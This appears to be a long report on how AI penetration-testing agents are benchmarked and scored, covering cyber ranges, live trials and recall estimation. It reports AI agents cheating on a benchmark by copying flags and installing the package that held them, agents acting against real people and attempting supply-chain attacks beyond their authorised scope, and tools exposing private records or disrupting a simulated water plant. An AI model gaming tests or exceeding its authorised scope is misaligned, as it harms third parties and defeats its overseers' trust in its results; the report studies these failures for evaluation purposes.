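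Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities are more realistic because the flaws come from real software. CyberGym-E2E, for example, has 920 tasks in which the agent must find a flaw in a program, write an input that triggers a crash, and repair the code. Software then checks that the input causes the crash, that the repair prevents it, and that the program still passes its ordinary tests. According to the survey by He and colleagues, agents completed 7.6% of these tasks from start to finish, but 82.3% when they only had to write the repair.

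Many such benchmarks give the agent a description of the flaw, so they don't test whether it can find the flaw on its own. In a 2024 study of 15 published vulnerabilities, GPT-4 exploited 87% of them with the description and 7% without it. Newer models would do far better, but the gap shows how much GPT-4 relied on the description.

The most realistic benchmarks simulate a network of several machines, often called a cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a range called The Last Ones. The agent starts with access to a simulated company network and tries to take over all of it in a 32-step attack. Anthropic's Mythos was the first AI to complete the attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. AISI records how many steps the agent completes as well as whether it finishes.

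| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | One target with a planted weakness | The right flag | Finding targets, moving between machines, defenders, reporting |
| Known vulnerability | One flawed program, often with a description of the flaw | A crash, control of the program or another set effect | Finding targets, moving between machines, defenders, most of the reporting |
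| Simulated network | Access to a network of several machines | The final goal, or the number of steps completed | Getting in from outside, usually defenders, reporting |

AISI acknowledged in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. Defences can change the results a great deal. In a benchmark cited by He and colleagues, no agent completed any task that required getting past a web application firewall, which filters malicious requests. The AI attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was noisy, but that would not have counted against it on a range without alarms.

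These success rules also usually ignore scope, so an agent that reached its goal by attacking a machine outside the test could still get full marks. In summer 2026, AISI discovered that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A penetration testing firm whose staff did that would be in serious legal trouble.

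Retries can make an agent look more dependable than it is. Many benchmarks count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance per attempt would solve a task within five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). This scoring is reasonable for a puzzle, because the agent can check each flag and try again, but a failed attempt on a customer's network can do damage. Happe and Cito give the example of EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit that often fails and can crash the target.

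Good scores on single steps also don't guarantee a complete attack. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right, and no second tries, would finish a 32-step attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²). On PentestEval, a benchmark with 346 tasks that each cover one stage of a penetration test, agents averaged 0.41 out of 1. Fully autonomous agents succeeded from start to finish less than 6% of the time.

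### Success without a list of weaknesses

Happe and Cito reviewed 19 research papers from 2023 to 2025, which used 18 test beds between them. All but two of the test beds had the agent attack one machine at a time, and none had an active defender. The median test bed had 15 tasks. Happe and Cito write that researchers ran each model between one and six times, though one of their tables lists a study with ten runs. Every paper reported whether the agent succeeded, but only six also tracked partial progress.

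The review also found that some test beds had no reliable ground truth. Researchers often borrowed machines built with deliberate flaws for students to practise on, and nobody had a complete list of those flaws. One team listed the types of flaw on its practice machine, but other guides to the same machine describe more, so its coverage figures were wrong. Another team used GOAD, a practice Windows network with dozens of attack routes. The team could count the machines and accounts that the agent took over, but could not calculate what share of the weaknesses the agent had found.

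An attacker needs only one way in, but a penetration tester's customer needs to know about all of them. Suppose a practice network has 20 weaknesses and an agent uses one of them to take full control. The benchmark records a complete success, but the agent's recall is 5%. In an early experiment by Happe and others, on a machine with many flaws, models kept exploiting the same easy ones. The researchers later put each type of flaw on its own machine. That showed which types a model could exploit, but not whether it would look for harder ones after finding an easy one.

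The July 2026 survey by He and colleagues covers 19 benchmarks, of which 11 mainly report success or failure, sometimes over several attempts. None of the 19 uses the quality of the final report as its main measure. The survey's yearly average of the best score on each benchmark fell from 30% in 2023, when only one benchmark had a usable figure, to below 15% in 2025–26. Models improved over that period, so the fall reflects harder benchmarks.

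Difficulty also varies greatly within a benchmark. In Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional contests, the slowest puzzle took people 747 times as long to solve as the quickest. A different mix of puzzles could have raised or lowered every model's score.

### Two figures that changed in the retelling

The survey by He and colleagues cites two figures as evidence that benchmark scores are unreliable. Both come from real studies, but the survey describes them inaccurately.

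The first concerns contamination, which happens when a model has seen a benchmark's solutions in its training data. According to the survey, researchers found 71 cases in which agents recalled flags from memory, and the mean success rate fell by 29% after they removed those cases. The original study, *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026), instead describes the 71 cases as attempts to cheat by an agent with a web search tool, and explicitly distinguishes this from memorisation. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 cases and looked up a published solution in the other eight. For one puzzle, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags, and printed the answer.

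The 29% is a poor measure of contamination. It comes from a separate experiment in which the team told its ordinary agent not to use anything it already knew about each puzzle. The agent ran with two models on 180 puzzles each, and the total solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. That is a relative fall of 29%, or 3.9 percentage points. A caption in the survey wrongly gives it as 29 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. The instruction also can't remove what a model has already learned, and it may have reduced the model's use of legitimate knowledge.

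The study has better evidence that old puzzles inflate scores. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests, which used new puzzles with no published solutions. The agents solved 6.3% of the live puzzles, compared with 14.4% of the older puzzles in NYU CTF Bench. The live puzzles may have been harder, though contest ratings suggest the difficulty was similar. The three models tested, all old by now, ranked in the same order on both sets.

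Happe and Cito suggest changing the usernames, passwords and file paths each time someone runs a benchmark, so that a memorised answer no longer works. They also recommend planting unique marker strings in the files. If a model can repeat a marker, it has probably trained on the benchmark. Neither measure would help against an agent that finds the answers online during the test, so testers also have to restrict web access or read the logs.

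The survey's other figure is a success rate of 25% to 85% for agents that repeated one scenario 100 times. A caption gives the number of agents as five, but the original study, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), tested four models, with 100 runs each. The target was a single machine with three badly secured services: a web shop, a remote login service and a file server. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small model qwen2.5-coder in 25.

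The range therefore reflects differences between models, not variation between runs of the same agent. The individual scores are better evidence that a single run can mislead. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 56 of 100 runs, so a single test would have been almost as likely to show failure as success.

Claude scored 61% mainly because of an outage. Anthropic's servers were overloaded during the test, which cut 39 runs short, and Claude succeeded in all of the other 61. Without the outage, it would probably have finished ahead of Gemini.

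The ranking also depended on how Erdem defined success. An agent succeeded on the file server if it listed a folder that contained a file of passwords. Gemini, which came first overall, went on to read the passwords in only two runs, while the small model that came last read them in 60. A customer might reasonably care more about whether an intruder can read the passwords than whether it can list the folder.

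### When the models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when leading models solve nearly everything in it, which creates the same ceiling effect as an antivirus test that every product passes. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July 2026 that public hacking tests were becoming saturated. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells AI attack testing. It used extra training and human expertise to get these scores, so they may not carry over to other tasks.

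AISI's results show how quickly a test can become too easy. The Decoder reported that no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Last Ones stayed difficult for longer, but a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range at the time, an attack on an industrial control system. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts in July.

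AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest one, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra completed one run fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra because an infrastructure fault stopped its last attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

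| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both figures may be too low, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. Even so, this is a much stronger result than completing The Last Ones, because the model found routes that the evaluators had not put there. Zorz's *AI models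 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Leaving out a planted route makes the test more realistic, but without a complete list of weaknesses, the evaluators can tell only that the model took over the network, not what share of the possible routes it found. Zero Energy was also too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, then too easy to separate the two Astra models. AISI could still compare models by the time and money they need, which is one of the measures Slater wants new benchmarks to include. AISI also plans to test other companies' models.

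Irregular, a testing company that works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, has benchmarks that leave models more room to improve. Its FrontierCyber tasks use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 14% and 17% on the first three levels. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for an AI.

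GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model must write a working exploit for a given vulnerability. That score did not show that the model would go beyond its authorised scope, as it did in independent tests reported in Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

A vendor can still run a saturated benchmark after every update to check that nothing has broken, and a buyer can use it to rule out weak products.

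### Government tests

Governments test models mainly to learn what attackers could do with them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a US framework to test whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had completed the framework by its deadline. The tests are meant to take place before a model's wide release, but AI companies can refuse to take part.

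Axios reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified benchmarking process. Keeping the tasks secret should stop them from leaking into training data and make it harder for companies to tune their models to the test. But buyers can't judge a test they know nothing about, and the results may be secret too.

In one government test, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and published the results a week after its release. The model performed well below the most capable recent models, both at writing exploits and on The Last Ones, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The results help a government decide how worried to be about a model that anyone can download, but they are less useful to a company choosing a penetration testing product,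 because the product may add a great deal of software to the model.

### A model is only part of the product

The consultancy Booz Allen tested models without that added software. Each model issued commands one at a time from its own machine, with no menu of tools. Half of the score came from finding flaws in compiled software and half from progress through a defended Windows network. The evaluators relied on network and security logs rather than the models' own accounts. Only Claude Mythos took full control of the network. But adding cheap control software erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

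Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluators should assess the whole system, including the model, its control software, its tools and how much freedom it has. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in making AI attacks sound urgent, but other evidence supports this argument. In the live contests that Lee and colleagues entered, GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the puzzles with one set of control software and 5.1% with another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 5.1% with either. A vendor therefore can't assume that control software that helps one model will help another.

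Even the same model and control software can get very different scores on the same benchmark. The survey gives 19.0% on NYU CTF Bench for the D-CIPHER system running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee's team got 10.6% with the same system and model, even though it allowed three attempts per puzzle. It had left out some puzzles, many because of faults such as missing files, and had connected the agent to the team's own software. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge the system.

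Results also depend on how much each attempt may spend. Lee's team stopped each attempt at about $3. If GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy had spent its $50 evenly, a $3 limit would have stopped it after about 19 minutes. A vendor that sells tests at a low fixed price may have to set a low spending limit or use a cheaper model for most of the work. Its customers would then get much weaker testing than the headline result suggests.

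A product can also do better than its model does alone. On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration testing tasks, an autonomous agent completed 21% and a version with human help completed 64%. The firms that CREST accredits for AI-enabled testing must keep people in charge, so an unsupervised model's score may understate what those firms can do. But AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, and a product built on the public version might refuse some of the same steps.

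A vendor could answer many of these questions by testing the product as sold, with its usual model, safeguards, budget and level of human help. It could run the test on the practice network with known weaknesses that CREST could ask firms to use, as long as it counted false findings as well as misses. Trials on live systems would be more realistic but could not show everything the product missed.

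## How do AI penetration testers perform on real targets, and how can that be scored?

In the best-documented trial on a live network, held in 2025, an AI penetration tester outscored nine of ten professionals but also reported more flaws that did not exist. Models have improved a great deal since. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the network had, so the trial could rank the testers but not measure their recall, the share of weaknesses each one found. Evaluators can estimate recall by pooling what many testers find, running each tool several times and checking how much the findings overlap, but these estimates are usually too high.

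### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran the trial on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked each to work at least ten hours. They also tested six existing AI agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS.

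In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and assigns jobs to other models, up to eight at once in this trial. A separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. When the supervisor marks the work as finished, the software summarises its progress and starts a new session. This kept ARTEMIS working for 16 hours, of which Lin and colleagues scored the first ten. Most of the other agents stopped early. OpenAI's Codex stopped within 20 minutes, two agents refused the task, and another got stuck in reconnaissance.

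The team ran ARTEMIS in two configurations, one using only GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models. The table shows seven of the 15 entries that found anything.

| Rank | Tester | Reports | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
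| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The control software made a large difference here. GPT-5 came seventh with ARTEMIS and last with CyAgent, a simpler agent. On the Cybench puzzles, it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap the team attributed to chance. A buyer comparing the two on puzzles alone would have thought them about equal.

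### What the scoring rule rewards

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for a mere piece of information to 8 for a critical flaw. It also earned points for how hard the flaw was to detect and to exploit, each rated from 1 to 10. If the tester confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, the team multiplied the exploit rating by −0.2:

score if exploited = severity + detection + exploit

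score if only confirmed = severity + detection − 0.2 × exploit

A critical flaw rated 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation earns 18 points if the tester exploits it and 8.4 if the tester only confirms it. If the flaw were easier to exploit, with a rating of 5, confirming it would earn 9. Testers therefore get slightly less credit for confirming a flaw that is harder to exploit, which seems odd.

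The rule also determined who won. The professional in fourth place had 13 valid findings, as many as the winner, and they were more severe (64 severity points against 44). The published ratings suggest that this tester exploited only three of them. Exploiting all 13 would have brought the tester's total score to about 153, far ahead of everyone else. Lin and colleagues favoured difficult exploits because they wanted to measure skill. A hospital that wanted a list of flaws to fix might prefer a tester who confirmed them without exploiting them.

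### Mistakes, costs and limits

The ten professionals submitted 71 reports, of which one was false and one was a duplicate. The two ARTEMIS configurations submitted 22, of which six were false and one was a duplicate. In one case, because the server answered "200 OK", ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

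ARTEMIS generally handled graphical pages badly. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control Windows machines through an unprotected web page, but ARTEMIS missed this and reported only minor faults in the same page. It did better than the professionals in another case. Six of them broke into a server through its management page, but none of the six got into an older server with the same flaw, because their browsers would not load its outdated page. ARTEMIS got in using a command-line tool that ignored the problem.

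The team later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. This suggests it could exploit the flaws but had not noticed where to look.

The study's abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. The $18 configuration came seventh, and almost half of its reports were invalid. The configuration that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional. The $18 and $59 figures cover only model fees. They exclude the time of the research team member who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and of the person from the university's IT department who monitored the network.

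One trial on one network can't show how AI compares with people in general. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, and a person may gain more than an AI from the extra time. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so the trial didn't show whether ARTEMIS could avoid detection. The winner had studied the university's public systems before the timed test began. ARTEMIS may also have had help, because an appendix says the team designed a second version after analysing how one of the best professionals had attacked the same network. It isn't clear whether the ranked runs used that version.

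The models in this trial are also old. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on GPT-6 models that are far more capable than the GPT-5 used here. ARTEMIS would very probably find more vulnerabilities running on one of those, but a buyer can't predict from the 2025 result how many false reports it would make.

### People with an AI assistant

Most firms give AI to a human tester instead of letting it work alone. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement with 40 people on a practice network. Such a network is less realistic than a university's, but it lets everyone start from the same state. The researchers paired participants by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI assistant, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours.

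People with the assistant averaged 15.3 findings, compared with 5.6 for those without. Thirteen of the 20 people with the assistant found flaws on the internal network, which outsiders could not reach directly, compared with three of the 20 without it. However, the highest individual score went to someone without AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar result from Hack The Box's puzzle contest, where teams with AI were faster but the top human team solved more.

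Yu and colleagues also let the same AI work alone. It made 22 findings, well above both averages, but never got into the internal network. This fits a review of 111 studies, described in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026), which found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages of an attack. A stronger model might well have got through, as the Astra models did on AISI's simulated network. Even so, a high count of findings can hide a tool's failure to get into the internal network.

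### What bug bounties can tell a buyer

Companies with bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws in their live systems. An AI from the vendor XBOW became the first non-human to top the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that hosts many of these programmes, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

XBOW published its own tally of nearly 1,060 reports in 2025. Companies had fixed the flaws in 130 reports and accepted another 303. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as "informative", which usually means that a report needs no action, and 36 as not applicable. Another 158 were awaiting a decision. Companies had accepted about 49% of the reports they had decided on (433 of 886). Counting duplicates as correct, because someone else had already reported those flaws, raises the figure to 72%.

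Outsiders judged these reports, which makes the tally better evidence than a vendor's demonstration. But XBOW's staff reviewed every report before sending it, so neither percentage measures the AI's own precision. The tally also doesn't show how many systems the AI attacked without finding anything, or what it missed. A leaderboard that rewards volume favors a tool that can run continuously. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW had reported many bugs, mostly of low to medium severity.

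### Ethiack's way of scoring

Since no live network comes with a full list of its flaws, the next best place to measure recall is a realistic practice target that experts have studied closely. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), Conde, Mendes and colleagues set out a way of scoring tools on such targets. Most of them work for Ethiack, a Portuguese company that sells AI penetration testing. They did not enter their own product, and they published their code and their list of flaws. The method has five steps:

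1. Experts write down every flaw they know of in the target, with a name, category and description.
2. A language model compares each of the tool's reports with each entry on the list. It judges by meaning, because the same flaw can be described in many ways, and it may mark several entries as possible matches.
3. A program pairs reports with entries, one to one, making as many pairs as it can. A paired report counts as correct. A report with no possible match counts as false, and one whose matches have all gone to other reports counts as a duplicate.
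4. From time to time, experts look at the unmatched reports. If one describes a real flaw, they add it to the list and the software scores every tool again.
5. Evaluators run each tool several times, then score both the separate runs and the combined findings.

The second step works well on the available evidence. Security researchers had sorted 50 reports into correct and false ones, and the model the team chose misclassified about one.

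The third step can give a tool too much credit for vague reports. Suppose an application has one database flaw in its login form and another in its search box. A tool submits one report about the login form and a second that says only that the site has a database flaw. The second report could match either flaw, so the program pairs the first with the login form and the second with the search box. The tool gets credit for both flaws, even if it never tested the search box. Experts could prevent this by requiring every report to give the flaw's exact location.

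Duplicates don't reduce precision under this method, though a customer still has to read them. If a tool submits ten reports, of which four are correct, four are duplicates and two are false, its precision is 67% (4 out of 6). Lin and colleagues treated duplicates as invalid, which would give 40% (4 out of 10).

Updating the list matters most for tools that find flaws the experts missed. Suppose a tool finds 12 of 20 listed flaws, plus five real ones that aren't on the list. At first its recall is 60%, and its precision is 71% because the five count as false positives. After the experts add them to the list, its recall is 68% (17 of 25) and its precision is 100%. But the list grows only when somebody finds something. If the application really has 40 flaws, the tool's true recall is 43%, and reviewing its reports won't reveal the other 23.

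### Three runs instead of one

Conde and colleagues tried the method on three deliberately flawed web applications with a total of 108 listed flaws. They tested nine combinations of agent and model, three times each, and none found every flaw in a single run. Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, and 81% of its findings were correct. With the same model, about 95% of the findings from Strix, an open-source agent, were correct, but it missed more flaws.

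An AI may take a different route each time, so several runs together can find many more flaws than a single run. In an invented example, an application has ten known flaws, and three runs find four, five and four of them. Average recall is 43% (13 out of 30). If the runs found seven different flaws between them, cumulative recall is 70%.

False findings accumulate too. If each run produces two, its precision is around 68%. If all six false findings are different, the combined precision falls to 54% (7 out of 13). If every run produces the same two, the combined precision rises to 78% (7 out of 9), and the customer has only two false findings to check.

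Both patterns appeared in the experiment. Combining three runs of Strix with Sonnet gave almost twice the recall of one run, and precision stayed high. PentAGI, another open-source agent, made so many new mistakes with the same model that, on a score that gives precision extra weight, its combined result was worse than its average single run. A customer would gain more from repeating Strix than from repeating PentAGI, but could not have learned this from their average scores.

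Cumulative figures can also mislead. A vendor that quotes recall over three runs should quote the cost of all three, and a rival whose tool costs a third as much should be allowed nine runs. Three runs are also too few to separate similar tools. Conde and colleagues found a 12-point gap in F1 between two set-ups that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). Anyone can download these three applications, so their flaws may have been in the models' training data.

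### Estimating what everyone missed

On a live network, evaluators can start by pooling every valid finding. The ten professionals in Lin's trial together found 49 different flaws. The network had at least that many, so the winner, with 13, found at most 27% of them, and ARTEMIS at most 18%. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws had only one or two finders. When testers keep finding flaws that nobody else has found, there are probably many more.

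The overlap between two testers gives a rough estimate of how many. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose tester A finds 12 flaws and tester B finds 10, and six are the same. B found half of A's flaws, so B presumably finds about half of all flaws. Since B found 10, there should be about 20 in total:

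estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the two found 16 (12 + 10 − 6), so they probably missed about four.

The method assumes that B is as likely to find a flaw that A missed as one that A found. That is rarely true, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find than others. If the network also has ten flaws that neither tester could ever find, the true total is 30, but the estimate doesn't change because the overlap is the same. In Lin's trial, an estimate based on the professionals' overlap would have left out the old server, since all of them relied on browsers that wouldn't load its page. Pairing a person with an AI should help, because they are likely to miss different flaws. The estimate can also be too high if, for example, one tester concentrates on websites and the other on Windows accounts, because they will share few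 findings even if each has been thorough.

Yu's trial provides enough real data to try the method. The group with AI made 104 distinct findings and the group without made 62, with 46 in common, so the estimated total is about 140 (104 × 62 / 46). The two groups together found 120, so by that estimate they missed about 20. They missed at least eight, because the AI working alone found eight that neither group had. The number missed could easily be above 20, since many people in both groups never reached the internal network.

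The average person with an AI assistant made 12% of the 128 known findings, and the average person without one made 4%. These aren't quite shares of weaknesses, because Yu and colleagues sometimes counted several findings for one weakness. A customer who commissions one eight-hour test should not assume that the report covers most of what is wrong.

### Who checks the findings?

A false report wastes its reader's time. Elastic, which runs its own bug bounty programme, estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. The company has historically received 600 to 850 reports a year, which would take 300 to 850 hours to review. AI-written reports increased sharply in the first half of 2026, and analysts spend most of their time on reports that lead to nothing.

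Checking reports at 45 minutes each changes the cost comparison between ARTEMIS and the professionals. The table assumes that everyone works for ten hours, that people cost $60 an hour, and that someone watches the AI throughout, as in the trial.

| | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | Average professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees or wages | $182 | $590 | $600 |
| Checking the reports | $495 | $495 | $320 |
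| Watching the AI | $600 | $600 | None |
| Valid findings | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Cost per valid finding | $213 | $187 | $133 |

On these assumptions, the cheap configuration costs the most per valid finding. If one person could safely watch five runs at once, the cost per finding would drop to about $133 for the cheap configuration, the same as for the professional, and to about $134 for the mixed configuration. The comparison therefore depends more on how closely people have to supervise the AI than on what the model costs. Wages understate what a testing firm charges, and the table ignores how serious the findings were.

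A vendor can reduce this checking by having ordinary software confirm each flaw. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, advises people not to trust a language model's claim to have found a vulnerability. NYU reports that XBOW uses fixed checks instead. For instance, if an AI claims it can read a secret file, a program can check whether the file's contents really came back. Such checks work less well for flaws in business rules, such as a discount code that customers can use twice, because the program must be given the rules the shop intended.

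Practitioners complain most about having to check findings. *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey by the vendor Pentest-Tools.com of 158 people who already used AI tools in penetration testing. About a third of those who answered the question about their biggest frustration named false or invented findings. Only 20% had a process for handling more than 500 possible flaws from one test. One respondent had spent two days sorting 300 findings, 250 of which were junk. That is about 20 minutes per useful finding, which might be acceptable if those 50 were serious. Fewer than one in five respondents were penetration testers and 22% were IT managers, so the results reflect the experience of people who receive AI findings at least as much as that of people who produce them.

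In Cobalt's *2026 AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026), a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners, 78% had known automated tools, including ordinary scanners, to miss a flaw. The share who preferred full automation had fallen by 20 percentage points in a year. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) describes this as a fall from 29% to 9% in the share of organisations relying entirely on AI, but Cobalt's own summary refers to preferences, which can change faster than practice. Cobalt also sells human-led penetration tests.

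A good report also shows the customer what to fix first. Reviewers in Lin's trial agreed with the mixed configuration's severity ratings for five of its nine valid findings and rated three of the other four as less serious. The professional in third place did only slightly better, with agreement on five of eight.

### Staying in bounds

In Yu's trial, 15 of the 20 people with an AI assistant tested something outside the authorised scope, compared with two of the 20 without one. The assisted group took 505 out-of-scope actions and the unassisted group took eight. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but after excluding them and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted people had still gone out of scope, compared with two of 16 unassisted. The AI working alone went out of scope 73 times. Lin and colleagues saw no such violations, perhaps because somebody was watching every run.

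The count of forbidden actions needs a careful definition. Yu and colleagues counted a scan of an entire forbidden subnet as one action, the same as a single operation against one forbidden machine. A customer would want to know which machines the tool touched and what it did there.

Their survey of 167 people with testing experience suggests that the problem grows as people hand over more of the work. Among the 60 who usually gave the AI a goal and let it plan the rest, 43% named straying outside the scope or safety limits as one of their most frequent problems. Among people who kept more control, the share was between 6% and 26%. One respondent said the AI could lose track of the limits when the software condensed a long conversation. The respondents had a median of three years' experience, and over a third did not work in security roles, so experienced professionals might manage the AI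 better.

A tool can also do damage without leaving its scope. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project at Stanford, Ho gave four models 30 minutes each on a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. A program checked every 20 seconds whether the system still worked. Other checks recorded how much private data the model had displayed and whether it had put the plant into an unsafe state.

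Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten flaws, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks while the model worked. GPT-5.1 Mini found eight of the website's 11 flaws without disrupting it, but displayed private records 21,619 times, counting repeats. A careful tester would have displayed only a handful to prove that the records were exposed. The other two models kept both systems running and displayed no private records, but neither found more than one flaw in either system. A buyer needs to see the safety figures alongside the findings, because a tool that does nothing would also cause no harm. One run per model on each system is too few to rank the models, but the results show that software can measure disruption and exposure automatically, at least in a simulation.

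## What would a test bed need to show?

Before anyone relies on a test bed's scores, its operators should show that it resembles real networks in the ways that affect results, and that its scores separate good tools from poor ones. They should also show that tools that rank highly in it do well in real use, and that another team can reproduce the results. They also have to keep the tools they test from reaching other people's systems, which both OpenAI and Anthropic failed to do in 2026.

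The Department of Defense asks its testers to check early that each requirement can be tested, both in principle and with a feasible test programme. Claims about a test bed should pass the same check. "Our network is realistic" fails because no result could contradict it. "A detector that catches 90% of attacks here will catch 85% to 95% of similar attacks in a hospital" passes, although testing it would take months.

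### Which details have to be realistic?

Operators can find out which features of a network matter by changing one at a time. Suppose a network detector catches 80% of attacks while simulated staff are at work and 95% when the staff are switched off. Attacks stand out more on the quiet network, so the operators must match the amount and variety of activity on real networks. If doubling the number of printers changes nothing, they needn't model printers carefully for that detector. They might still need to when testing an AI penetration tester, which could break into a printer.

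Giveaway signs are harder to deal with. Nichols and colleagues say that preventing easy signs of malicious activity was a particularly challenging part of running Oak Ridge's contests. Operators can look for such signs by training a simple model on details that have nothing to do with attacking, such as machine names, times of day and the packet counter that gave away the attacks in the 1999 DARPA data. If that model can pick out the attacks, a product might be relying on the same details.

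A similar check works for harmless activity. The operators mix recordings from the test bed with recordings from several real hospitals and train a model to tell them apart. The model will probably succeed, but it could probably tell two real hospitals apart as well, so a fair standard is that the test bed should be no easier to distinguish from a hospital than one hospital is from another.

### Telling good tools from poor ones

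A test bed should at least rank systems correctly when the order is easy to predict. The operators can run a detector with its current model, with a year-old model and with the model switched off, and check that the scores fall in that order. For an AI penetration tester, they can compare a strong model and a weak one in the same control software. If the scores barely differ, the test is too easy, too hard or measuring something other than the model's ability.

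Two leading products will differ much less than that, so the operators also need enough runs. If the tools' true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent runs that each tool needs is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

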